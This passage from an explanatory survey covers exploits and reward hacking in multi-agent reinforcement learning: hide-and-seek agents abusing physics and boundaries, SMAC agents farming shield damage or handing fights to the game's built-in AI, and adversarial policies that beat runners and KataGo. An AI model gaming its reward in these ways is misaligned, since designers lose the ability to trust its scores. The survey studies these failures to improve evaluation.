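The other exploits received much less attention, and accounts of them differ. Packt Hub, another technology news site, reproduced OpenAI's short descriptions in 2019. In these, hiders would "in rare cases" take a box and run with it endlessly when leaving the play area carried no penalty. Baker and colleagues mention the same behaviour, with the box serving as a shield. In Dharna and colleagues' stronger version, the early arena had no boundary, hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever, and they always won.

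The object is probably the same in both accounts, because an elongated box looks like a section of wall. "Rare" and "always" are also compatible if the trick appeared in few training runs but was unbeatable in those. A hider that moves away at its pursuer's speed, with a screen between them, stays hidden for all 144 scoring steps. Still, the 2019 account is the safer source on how often this happened, because the designers wrote it at the time of the work.

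The accounts also differ about the repair. Packt Hub's text mentions only the penalty, while Dharna and colleagues say that the team added walls and then the penalty, presumably as a backup. In the published environment, the outer walls changed position between episodes and were sometimes absent, so in some episodes the penalty alone must have kept the agents in the play area.

The paper's formal definition calculates reward at every step, so an agent that stays outside loses 10 points per step and gains at most 1. This makes leaving for good pointless, though a brief excursion could still bring a net gain if it kept the hiders out of sight for long enough afterwards. If the penalty applied only once, it would be small compared with the 144 points an agent could gain at most by leaving.

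Hiders also learned to remove the ramps from the play area. Packt Hub reports only that they did this by abusing the contact physics. Dharna and colleagues add that the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall. Unlike box surfing, this was a real failure of the simulated physics. It also contradicts, at least for ramps, Quanta Magazine's claim that the simulator prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls.

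No source describes a specific repair for this exploit, but a simpler version of the arena had a penalty that would have discouraged it. In this "quadrant" version, both teams received a negative reward if they took an object outside the environment. *AutoDIME* (2022), a study of automatic environment design that used a slightly modified quadrant arena, sets this penalty at −10, the same as for an agent that leaves the environment. Hiders in the quadrant arena could shut themselves in a single room with one or two doors. Agents could lock boxes but not ramps, so hiders had even more reason to remove the ramp. They learned to pull it into their room before blocking the doors, which kept it from the seekers without incurring the penalty.

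Seekers could also launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Dharna and colleagues omit this exploit, and none of the accounts mentions a fix.

A variant described in an appendix to the paper shows how little a penalty may change. In this food-protection game, two seekers earned reward by collecting 50 food pellets scattered around the centre, and three hiders lost the same amount. The hiders had seven elongated boxes and 100 steps to prepare before the seekers could move. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build one large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, after about 70 billion training samples, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and fenced them in with boxes.

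The program had stopped the seekers from acting, but the hiders could still move them. The hiders received a penalty of 1 for going too close to the wall after the preparation phase. When Baker and colleagues removed this penalty, the hiders learned the trap in half the time, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied from the beginning of the episode, training took twice as long, but the hiders still learned to trap the seekers by standing in the permitted area and pushing them into the corner with a long box. Fixing the seekers to the floor during the preparation phase would have ruled out the strategy, whereas the penalty changed only how long it took to learn and some of its details.

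### What a smaller experiment would have missed

The default model took 34 hours and 31.7 billion simulated steps to reach ramp defence. At the same speed, box surfing would have appeared after about four days and surf defence after about five. A team limited to two days of training would have seen no new strategy after ramp defence. It could reasonably have reported four stages, all of them expected, and would have had no evidence that the movement rule was a problem.

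The amount of data in each update also mattered. The default batch contained 64,000 short sequences of ten steps. Halving this to 32,000 made training take more hours but hardly changed the number of episodes needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence, the fourth stage. Baker and colleagues write that these runs "never converged". OpenAI wrote more carefully in its announcement that they did not reach the fourth stage in the allotted number of episodes, so they might have reached it with more training.

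When Baker and colleagues limited the network that estimates future reward during training to what each agent could see, training never got past ramp use in the time allowed. Larger policies needed fewer episodes. VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team* reports that increasing the number of parameters from 0.5 million to 5.8 million made training 2.2 times as efficient in its use of experience.

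The arena's layout also made a large difference. In one series of runs, Baker and colleagues kept the batch size constant and removed sources of random variation.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
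| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

The agents reached all six stages when the arena had random walls, even with only one agent per team and boxes that were always the same, but they never got beyond four without walls. A likely reason is that existing walls make forts easier to build. A hider in a room may need only one or two boxes to close it, while a lone hider on an open floor has to build every side within 96 steps. In two of the wall-free settings with one agent per team, the hiders gave up on forts and ran away using boxes as movable shields, much as they had in the arena without a boundary.

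Testing new code on a simplified environment first, a common practice, would have given the designers false confidence here. The description of the wall-free arena doesn't suggest that Baker and colleagues changed how agents moved or grabbed, so the mechanics that allow box surfing were presumably present in every row of the table. Yet the agents never discovered it without walls. With one agent per team, they did not reach the ramp defence that made surfing useful. With teams of up to three, they reached that defence but still did not surf. A low number of stages therefore shows only what a particular training run found, and the arena may permit much more.

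Small changes to the rules could also determine whether a behaviour appeared at all. In another variant, hiders earned extra reward for eating food that disappeared and reappeared at random within a central square. When the square was a sixth as wide as the arena, they learned to build a fort around it after 15 billion samples. At a fifth of the width, this took 45 billion. At a quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Baker and colleagues also found that giving each agent its own lock, instead of one shared by the team, could greatly increase the amount of training needed. These results do not let a designer predict how much training is enough to rule out an exploit in another environment. Baker and colleagues learned that 110 million episodes had not been enough in theirs only by training for longer.

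### Skills outside the game

To find out what the agents had gained from this practice, Baker and colleagues tested them on five new tasks. They compared agents that had first learned hide-and-seek with agents that had first learned by count-based exploration and agents that started from random settings. Count-based exploration, like the novelty reward that kept the Pokémon player in its starting town, rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely encountered.

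In the counting task, the agent watched six boxes disappear to the left or right behind walls, and a small added network had to predict from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. In a second task, the agent had to find a box, lock it and return to its starting point. In a third, it had to lock four boxes in an order it had to discover. The other two tasks tested building, with the agent placing boxes on marked sites in one and building a shelter around a cylinder in the other.

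The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the agents trained by exploration and those that started from random settings on three tasks: locking a box and returning, locking boxes in order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploration agents at counting. At building a shelter, they reached the same final performance as the agents that started from random settings but took slightly longer to learn. OpenAI described the overall improvement as not drastic, and most of the comparisons used only three training runs per group.

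The shelter result is the most revealing because the hiders had practised building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. OpenAI concluded that the agents had the skill in the game but could not use it elsewhere after a small amount of further training. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the scene more easily than what they had learned about acting in it. The test setup may have contributed, since the researchers reset the last layer of the policy network, which turns its internal features into actions, before every task.

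They also tested agents taken from each of the six stages. Agents from the last stage did 20 per cent better than agents from the first at locking a box and returning to it, so longer training seemed to improve memory or navigation. But on the two building tasks, agents from the running-and-chasing stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the rest. In these tests, learning to build forts, climb ramps and surf seemed to give the agents almost nothing they could apply to other building tasks.

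The agents coped better with small changes to the game itself. Baker and colleagues increased the number of hiders from at most three to as many as six, and the number of ramps from two to three or four, without retraining the agents. The hiders' reward declined only gradually. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to train agents for one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of humans and higher animals to solve new problems. On this evidence, the hide-and-seek agents were well adapted to one niche, as one would expect if they had learned to exploit the quirks of a particular program.

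### Later versions and a loose replication

The closest attempt to repeat the training came from a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023). *SRL* describes their system for spreading reinforcement learning across thousands of processors. They report that it matched the solution quality of OpenAI's own training system in hide-and-seek up to five times faster, and that it also solved a harder variant of the game with more than 15,000 processor cores. This is good evidence that the 2019 result did not depend on software that only OpenAI had, though the experiment still needs a lot of computing.

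Other researchers have used the quadrant arena, where training takes much less compute. *AutoDIME* and *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) both report four stages there, and the latter used only one seeker, one box, one ramp and episodes of 80 steps. Baker and colleagues had seen the same progression in their quadrant runs. These results support the first four stages but provide little evidence about surfing, because the seekers have nothing to climb if a hider keeps the ramp in its room.

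Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, changed far more. Their agents could fly, so the environment had no ramps. Its rooms had windows and doors that hiders could block with movable props. Hiders received a reward for each opening they closed, and training used four levels of increasing difficulty. The hiders learned to run away and then to barricade themselves in. The seekers learned to fly in through unblocked windows, which Kamal and colleagues consider equivalent to ramp use.

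The central claim of the 2019 experiment was that agents would learn to build shelters without a reward for building. An experiment that rewards hiders for closing doors cannot test this claim, but it does show that a designer who knows which behaviour to encourage can obtain it with much less training. In a 3.3-million-step comparison, hiders that started on the hardest level learned only to run away.

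Kamal and colleagues also claim a large gain in speed, reporting that their agents built shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI's. But OpenAI's figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, which comes to 6 billion steps. Kamal and colleagues also compare their batch size of 3,072 with OpenAI's 64,000, but each of OpenAI's 64,000 items was a sequence of ten steps. The correct figures would make both differences larger than they claim, but the ratio doesn't measure the efficiency of the learning method because the two games have different rewards, bodies and rules.

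Their agents also found exploits, though not the ones from 2019, and the replication did not test box surfing. Because of an error in the simulated physics, seekers passed through walls when something hit them at high speed. Hiders avoided a badly chosen penalty for colliding with a seeker by wedging themselves motionless into corners of the boundary. Kamal and colleagues conclude that designing the environment to prevent such behaviour could save a great deal of training time.

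*AgentGarten* (October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents built on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. These agents saw the arena as images. After each round they wrote down what had worked and what had gone wrong, and the next round's agents read these notes. They began to build shelters and use ramps within a handful of games, where Baker and colleagues' agents had needed tens of millions. According to the abstract, the agents learned in 4 rounds what had taken conventional reinforcement learning millions. That comparison leaves out what the models had already learned, which almost certainly included what ramps and barricades are for. Still, the result suggests that much of the training in 2019 was needed because those agents started with no knowledge. If so, designers who use pretrained agents may have far less time to notice a flaw in an arena before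 the agents can exploit it.

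## Flaws found in multi-agent benchmarks since 2019

A flaw in a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which many teams compare their algorithms, can affect hundreds of papers, whereas the exploits in hide-and-seek mainly affected one team's conclusions. The best-studied case is SMAC, which *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced as a common test for cooperating agents. Until then, researchers had mostly used small games of their own making, so their results were hard to compare.

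### One agent per soldier

SMAC consists of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit, whereas a human player commands the whole army from above. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy army. An agent sees other units only within a distance of nine and can shoot only within six, and it cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. At each step it can stop, move in one of four directions or attack a particular enemy in range. Running out of time counts as a defeat.

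In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, all agents receive the same reward, so a unit that dies drawing enemy fire gains as much from a victory as the survivors do. In the simplest version, the team gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Samvelyan and colleagues recommended a shaped reward, which also rewards damage and kills. This gives untrained agents, which rarely win, some reward for damaging enemies.

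### Paid twice for the same shield

Some StarCraft units have shields that take damage before the unit's health does and recover if the unit isn't hit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that his agents learned to exploit this by letting an enemy's shields recover and shooting them down again, even when they could have killed the enemy.

An invented battle shows why this earns reward. The reward values come from *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), a lightweight re-creation of SMAC. The team earns one point for each point of health or shield it removes, 10 for a kill and 200 for winning. The program then scales the total so that a normal victory earns 20.

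Suppose a team faces two enemies, each with 100 health and 50 shield points. A normal victory earns 300 points for damage, 20 for kills and 200 for winning, a total of 520. By step 40 of a 200-step battle, the team has killed one enemy and stripped the other's shields, for 210 points. It can now finish the second enemy for another 310, or it can repeatedly back off, let the shields recover and shoot them down again, earning 50 points every ten steps.

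| Plan from step 40 | Further points | Scaled total for the battle | Further points, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the enemy at once | 310 | 20.0 | 310 |
| Shoot down the shields 16 times and never win | 800 | 38.8 | 378 |
| The same, but finish the enemy at step 200 | 1,110 | 50.8 | 440 |

The last column discounts rewards because training algorithms usually value early rewards more than late ones. Samvelyan and colleagues counted a reward k steps away at 0.99ᵏ of its value. In this example, shooting down the shields still scores higher than winning at once, but it would not if each recovery took 20 steps instead of ten. The team could then do this eight times for 400 undiscounted points, which would be worth only 180 after discounting, or 242 with a victory at the end, compared with 310 for winning at once. Whether the loophole is worth using can therefore depend on the discount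 factor, which is a training setting and not part of the game's rules.

When recovery takes ten steps, the third plan earns the most reward with or without discounting, and it ends in victory. A designer who checked the win rate would see nothing wrong with it, but would immediately notice the second plan, which earns a high reward without winning.

Dharna and colleagues write that the designers patched the exploit, but they do not describe the repair. Deducting points whenever shields recover would work, because damaging a shield and letting it recover would then earn nothing. The published reward may not do this. Michalski and colleagues note that a team's total can exceed the nominal maximum of 20 because health and shields regenerate, so teams still seem to earn some points for repeated damage.

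### Letting the game fight

In the other exploit, mentioned earlier, agents ran out of the zone where the learning code controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team saw reward going up and thought their agents were learning to win skirmishes. They discovered the exploit only when they looked at the behaviour and saw that the agents had learned to leave the zone, which handed the fight to a "pretty competent" program.

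Foerster says that this happened in experiments without a shaped reward. The agents were therefore rewarded for the result of the battle, which was the designers' real goal. Designers often guard against reward hacking by tracking the real goal separately from the reward, but that would not have helped here because both were going up. The designers had not measured who did the fighting. They could have logged how many of each unit's orders came from the learned policy, but they would have needed to suspect the problem first.

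An idle unit in StarCraft II normally fires back when attacked. Besides changing the boundary, Samvelyan and colleagues removed this smaller source of help from the agents' units.

Dharna and colleagues' summary of these cases conflicts with other accounts on two points. They say the second exploit appeared after the first was fixed, while Foerster places it in "the first experiments". They also say that learning agents controlled both armies, but in Samvelyan and colleagues' work the scripted AI controlled the enemy army. This difference matters for the shield exploit because a learning enemy might have found a way to punish a team that kept backing off.

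### Winning almost blind

An environment can also be easier than its designers believe. Agents then reach high scores without any exploit, but the scores are poor evidence of the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. SMAC was supposed to test whether agents could coordinate when each saw only part of the battle. By 2022, other researchers had cited it more than 600 times, and the best algorithms were winning nearly every battle on most maps.

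In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this by training policies that received only the current step number and the agent's own identity number. Because such a policy cannot observe the environment, it can learn only a schedule of orders, such as "unit 3 moves east at step 12".

The near-blind policies trained with MAPPO, a version of proximal policy optimisation for teams, did as well as fully sighted ones on several maps, including one with 24 units on each side. They did clearly worse on maps where eight soldiers faced nine, or 27 faced 30, but still won often. Ellis and colleagues then tried QMIX, another standard algorithm, on the maps that MAPPO had not solved completely. At least one of the two algorithms found a good near-blind policy on all but four maps. One of those four requires six units to block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers.

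The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) had too little randomness. Every battle on a given map began with the same units in the same places, and little was left to chance afterwards. If nothing in a game is random, the same orders always lead to the same battle, so some fixed sequence of orders works as well as any policy that responds to observations. Hidden information also hardly matters in such a game, because agents have nothing to find out. Even where it might have mattered, SMAC's agents mostly saw the same things, because they started close together and could see further than they could shoot.

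The near-blind policies had one source of information besides the step number. SMAC gives every agent a list of the actions currently open to it, and an attack on an enemy appears on the list only if that enemy is in range. Ellis and colleagues left the list available in this test, so the policies' attacks could depend slightly on what was happening in the battle. The policies' success therefore somewhat overstates how predictable the battles were.

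Ellis and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on which actions an agent may choose. They took trained QMIX networks, which estimate the team's expected future reward, and trained a second network to reproduce those estimates with all information about the units hidden. On all but one of the maps they tested, the average error was below 12 per cent of the mean estimate, so the step number alone was enough to predict fairly well how a battle would go.

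### The redesign

At the start of each battle, SMACv2 draws each team's units at random from three types. It also randomises the starting positions, either by placing the armies as mirror images on opposite sides of the map or by surrounding the agents' team along four diagonals. An agent's unit type and starting position are therefore no longer known in advance. Units keep their StarCraft II sight and attack ranges, except that no attack range is shorter than two.

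Near-blind policies failed on every map of the new version, even though they received the list of available actions. This supports the view that they had succeeded on the earlier version mostly because it was predictable. Sighted agents won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal in number, and very few when their 20 units faced 23.

Random starts force agents to observe their surroundings, but not necessarily to rely on teammates. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can keep seeing it. The others must infer where to aim from that agent's behaviour. They also removed the list of available actions from this variant, because an agent could have used it to detect enemies it was not supposed to see. With six agents against five enemies, teams nearly solved some maps when every agent could see every enemy in range,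 but struggled to win even a modest share of battles under the new rule. Giving each teammate a 50 per cent chance of seeing the enemy helped very little.

### An audit of 37 tasks

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended this kind of check to 37 tasks from several popular benchmarks. A Dec-POMDP is a formal model of a team whose members share one reward but each see only part of the state. In theory, playing well requires an agent to remember what it has seen and infer what its teammates know. The study examined how often trained agents needed to do either.

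One study tested the value of memory by training matched pairs of policies, one with a memory and one that reacted only to the current observation, with ten random seeds for each setting. Memory brought a statistically significant improvement in 16 of the 37 tasks (43 per cent). Yet the trained policies' actions depended to some extent on the past in all 37, so agents often learned to keep track of things that did not help them.

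The 16 tasks where memory helped included all 12 battles from SMAX, a faster imitation of SMAC, and nine of those battles used old-style maps. This can be reconciled with the results of Ellis and colleagues, whose near-blind agents did well on many such maps. An agent following a fixed schedule has to know how far through it is. Ellis and colleagues gave their agents the step number, but an agent without it may use memory just to keep track of time. A benefit from memory therefore doesn't show that agents are inferring anything about hidden enemies.

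To measure reliance on teammates, Tessera and colleagues estimated

I(hᵢ, oᵢ ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ),

where h is an agent's history, o its current observation and a its action. This quantity, a conditional mutual information, is the amount that agent i's history and observation reveal about agent j's next action beyond what agent j's own reveal. It was above the threshold in 26 tasks. In the cooking game Overcooked, it rose from one of five layouts in the original, where everybody sees everything, to nine of eleven in a second version whose designers had deliberately hidden information. In SMAX it was the same for old-style and new-style maps, at two-thirds of each. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the SMACv2 redesign may not have made teammates' private information more important, as its designers had intended. They tested only three new-style maps, though, and the harder variant with hidden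 enemies was not among the tasks they list.

The count of 26 is also less reliable than the count of 16. Tessera and colleagues treated a value as meaningful if it exceeded the average obtained after shuffling the agents' actions, and they took the highest value across agents and training methods. They chose this rule to avoid wrongly declaring a property absent, but it makes false positives likely, because a value would exceed that average about half the time even with no real dependence.

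All these measures describe trained policies, and a task can require more than those policies learned. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to remember one another's hints. Memory brought no significant gain there, apparently because the training algorithms failed to make good use of it, so the result is better evidence of the algorithms' limits than of what the game requires.

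### Beating fighters by lying down

Scripted enemies like those in SMAC do not learn to exploit weaknesses in the agents they face. Self-play opponents do, but only in the situations that arise during their shared training. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens outside those situations, using the simulated wrestlers, runners and kickers that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play.

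"Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" froze one trained fighter, the victim, and trained a new opponent rewarded only for beating it. Since the victim no longer learned, it was in effect part of the environment, and an ordinary single-agent algorithm was enough. The opponent could not read the victim's network or alter its observations except by moving its own body. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of what the victim had received.

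In the game where a blocker has to stop a runner from crossing a line, the new blocker won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a blocker trained by normal self-play. It never stood up, but lay on the ground moving its limbs in odd ways, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test why the runner lost, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from it. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker almost every time, so it had been losing because of what it saw. However, it did worse against normal blockers. The attacks worked less well on the four-legged ants than on the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggested that a body with more joints gives an attacker more ways to produce unfamiliar observations.

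The original rewards may help explain why the runners were so unprepared. A successful blocker earned nothing unless it was standing at the end, so self-play favored blockers that stayed upright, and runners would have had little practice against an opponent on the floor. Gleave and colleagues counted any failure to cross as a win for the blocker, so their attacker was trained on a slightly different reward. The runner's task was the same in both cases, so its losses still count as failures.

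Retraining the victim against a particular attacker protected it from that attacker, but when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new opponent that beat it. The new opponent won partly by tripping the runner, which is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do.

### The dispute over KataGo

A simulated runner is not very good at running, so weak victims could explain the result. KataGo, by contrast, is far stronger than any human at Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in the work now titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a frozen copy of this program, much as Gleave and colleagues had done with the fighters.

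The first attack on KataGo exploited the way games end and are scored. The attacker secured a small corner and scattered a few hopeless stones through the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, far ahead by any normal judgement, passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. The game was scored under Tromp–Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go and count an empty region for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. Most of KataGo's territory touched the scattered stones, so it did not count.

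Go players objected that this was not a real defeat, because human opponents agree at the end which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting, and KataGo would then have won easily. Wang and colleagues replied that researchers usually evaluate Go programs under Tromp–Taylor rules, which these games used. KataGo did lose under those rules, and it could have prevented this by capturing the stray stones before passing. But the attack was very little evidence of how well KataGo plays Go as people understand it.

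Wang and colleagues then removed the cause of the dispute by giving KataGo a fixed rule that stopped it from passing too early, and trained a new attacker against this protected version. The new attacker found a different weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The capture is real under any rules. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs can beat the attacker.

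Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. He beat the program at Go as humans play it, which answers the objection about scoring.

Defences have helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three by training a fresh attacker against each. For the first, KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the ring position to its training. Tseng and colleagues built the other two, one by training through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and one by using a different type of neural network.

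| Defence | Fresh attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the attacks that were already known. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples but not the general threat. Go is a favourable case for the defender because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the programs were already extremely strong.

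### Unfamiliar partners

Cooperating agents can depend on the partners they trained with. Suppose two agents have to pass each other in a corridor and score 1 if both keep to the same side. Every pair trained together will settle on left or right and score 1 every time. But if half the pairs choose left and half choose right, agents from different pairs will collide about half the time, a problem that can't be seen in the training scores.

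*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Dueñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark built around this problem. Agents first train together in one of its games. In the test, "background" players fill some of the places, using policies that the designers trained beforehand and then froze. The tested agents have never encountered these players, and the score is the tested agents' average reward. The tested agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. The first release had more than 80 such tests.

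In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game mentioned earlier, apples grow only while somebody keeps the river clean, and cleaning itself earns no reward. A group trained together may do well because two members always clean while the rest eat. Its score does not show whether the eaters would start cleaning if nobody else did. Melting Pot can test this by placing the eaters among players who never clean. It can also place the cleaners in a group where others already clean. When Leibo and colleagues tested standard algorithms this way, they found weaknesses that the training scores had not revealed.

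These tests use a fixed set of partners that designers thought of and trained. They measure how well agents handle a range of plausible unfamiliar partners, whereas Gleave and colleagues searched for the opponent the agent would do worst against. A designer preparing background players for the runner would probably have included fast, heavy and clumsy blockers, but not one that lay down and waved its limbs.

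## Environments generated by algorithms and learned models

The designers of a hand-made environment choose every layout and partner, and agents can come to depend on those choices, as the near-blind StarCraft policies depended on fixed starting positions. A program can generate the environments instead. Agents that train in thousands of generated worlds should learn skills that work in most of them, and no single designer has to foresee every situation.

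Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) generalised this approach in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer supplies an environment but leaves some settings open, such as the positions of walls, for an algorithm to fill in. Each complete set of settings is a level. The simplest algorithm, domain randomisation, picks the settings at random. But randomly placed walls seldom form anything like a maze, and the levels don't get harder as the agent improves. More elaborate methods choose levels based on how agents perform in them.

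### Obstacle courses and invented games

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and Clune, 2019) generates obstacle courses for a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world and pairs each course with its own agent. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes the method in three steps. First, POET periodically makes slightly altered copies of the courses whose agents score above a set minimum. It then trains each agent on its own course. Finally, it tests every agent on every course, and if another agent does better than the course's own, a copy of the better agent replaces it.

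The last step matters because the best preparation for a hard course may be a different course rather than an easier version of it. Wang and colleagues report that POET solved many courses that agents could not learn by training on them directly or on a sequence of progressively harder versions of them.

The courses were all rather alike. According to *AI-GAs* (2019), a paper from the same research group, POET could vary only the ruggedness of the ground and the sizes of gaps and obstacles. However long it ran, it could not produce a door or a second walker, because its designers had provided no settings for them.

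*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's XLand, which offered far more variety. XLand generated both three-dimensional worlds, with ramps, several floor levels and movable objects, and the games that two or three players played in them. A goal combines simple statements, such as "I am holding a yellow sphere" or "my opponent can see me". A game lasts 900 steps, and a player earns 1 point for each step at which its goal is true. About 200 such statements allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games, and a nine-by-nine grid of tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts.

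Most of these combinations are useless for training at any given moment, because the agent either cannot score in them or has nothing left to learn. Stooke and colleagues therefore used a proposed task for training only if the agent rarely scored highly in it, the agent usually did better than a player acting at random, and the random player scored poorly. The program checked these conditions using ten episodes per player. Without this filter, agents scored in significantly fewer tasks.

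After the final agent had trained on about 700,000 games, Stooke and colleagues tested it on 11,746 tasks that had not appeared in training. It earned some reward in 95 per cent of them, including every one that humans could do. This is a low standard, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough to meet it. They also compared the agent with a reference score for each game, based on the best mixture of agents they had trained. The agent reached 112 per cent of the reference in the median game and 82 per cent at the tenth percentile, so it was competent in most games, though the reference was not perfect play. It earned an average of 585 out of a possible 900 on 42 further handwritten tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

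### What the generated worlds share

These results are good evidence that generating environments makes agents less dependent on one layout or one set of rules for winning. They are much weaker evidence about exploits, because all XLand's worlds run on the same code. Players always have the same controls and movement, objects follow similar physics, and every landscape uses the same limited set of tiles. An error in the movement rule like the one behind box surfing would have been present in all 10¹⁶ layouts.

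Suppose a generator made new racetracks for the boat that circled in a lagoon for points, and only one track in 50 had a suitable lagoon. A boat that always steered in circles would do badly. But a boat that could see the lagoon might still learn to circle whenever it found one, with a fiftieth of the practice. An exploit that depends on the rules of movement, such as box surfing, would lose no practice, because every level allows it.

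Variety can favour this kind of exploit. When an agent cannot memorise a layout, training favours behaviour that works in every layout, and an exploit that does so looks like a general skill when designers test the agent in new worlds. In the hide-and-seek experiment, agents discovered box surfing only in arenas with random walls. Such variation helps designers find flaws if they are watching for them, but is harmful otherwise.

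Dennis and colleagues suggest that generated environments could reveal troublesome cases before anyone deploys a system. This is plausible for cases that an algorithm can create by varying the environment's open settings. If a maze's only open settings are the positions of the walls, the start and the goal, no algorithm will generate a level that tests what happens when two agents swap places.

### A generator rewarded for regret

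Designers also have to decide which levels are worth training on. They want levels that the agent fails but could have solved, and they can find these by measuring regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent obtained. Rewarding a generator whenever the agent fails doesn't work, because the easiest way to make an agent fail is to wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from such a level.

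The best achievable return is usually unknown. In their method, called PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent. The agent they wanted to train is the protagonist, the second agent is the antagonist, and a third network, the generator, designs the levels. In the maze experiments, the generator first placed the agent's starting point, then the goal, and then one obstacle after another. Both agents played the finished maze, and the program calculated

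estimated regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

where U is the return in that level. The generator and the antagonist both received this number as their reward, and the protagonist received its negative. The process then started again with a new maze.

Three invented levels show what the formula rewards.

| Level | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
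| Hard but solvable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Rigged for the antagonist | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 |

The first two rows show why the method is used. The generator gains nothing by walling off the goal, because the antagonist fails too, but it gains from a maze that one agent can solve and the other can't yet. The regret estimate in the first row may be a little low, since the true regret is 0.65 if perfect play would earn 0.95.

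In the third row, some feature of the level lets the antagonist succeed but makes success impossible for the protagonist. The protagonist's true regret is 0 because it could not have done better, yet the formula gives 1.0, the highest value in the table. A generator that found such levels would receive more reward than one that built good mazes, but the protagonist would learn as little from them as from a level with a walled-off goal. This is very unlikely in an ordinary maze, because both agents face the same walls.

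A single game gives a noisy estimate of regret, so Dennis and colleagues had both agents play each level several times and subtracted the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best. Suppose a level can always be solved for a return of 1, but each agent currently solves it only half the time. The difference between their averages is 0, although the true regret is 0.5. With four attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so the expected estimate is 15/16 − 1/2, or about 0.44, which is much closer. However, a level decided purely by a coin toss would also score about 0.44, although its true regret is 0.

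The difficulty of the levels should rise by itself. If agents get more reward for finishing faster, the antagonist scores best in easy levels, so the generator gets the highest reward from the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist can solve that level, the generator has to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues also proved that if no player can gain by changing its policy, and the generator and antagonist together are doing the best they can against the protagonist, then the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret over all levels. If success and failure are clearly separated and some policy succeeds in every solvable level, a policy with the smallest worst-case regret will also succeed in all of them. However, the researchers acknowledge that learning with several agents may never settle into the state that the guarantee assumes.

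The method helped most with difficult mazes. The researchers trained agents with five random seeds and gave each agent ten attempts at human-designed mazes.

| Method of choosing levels | Success in the Labyrinth | Success in the Maze |
|---|---|---|
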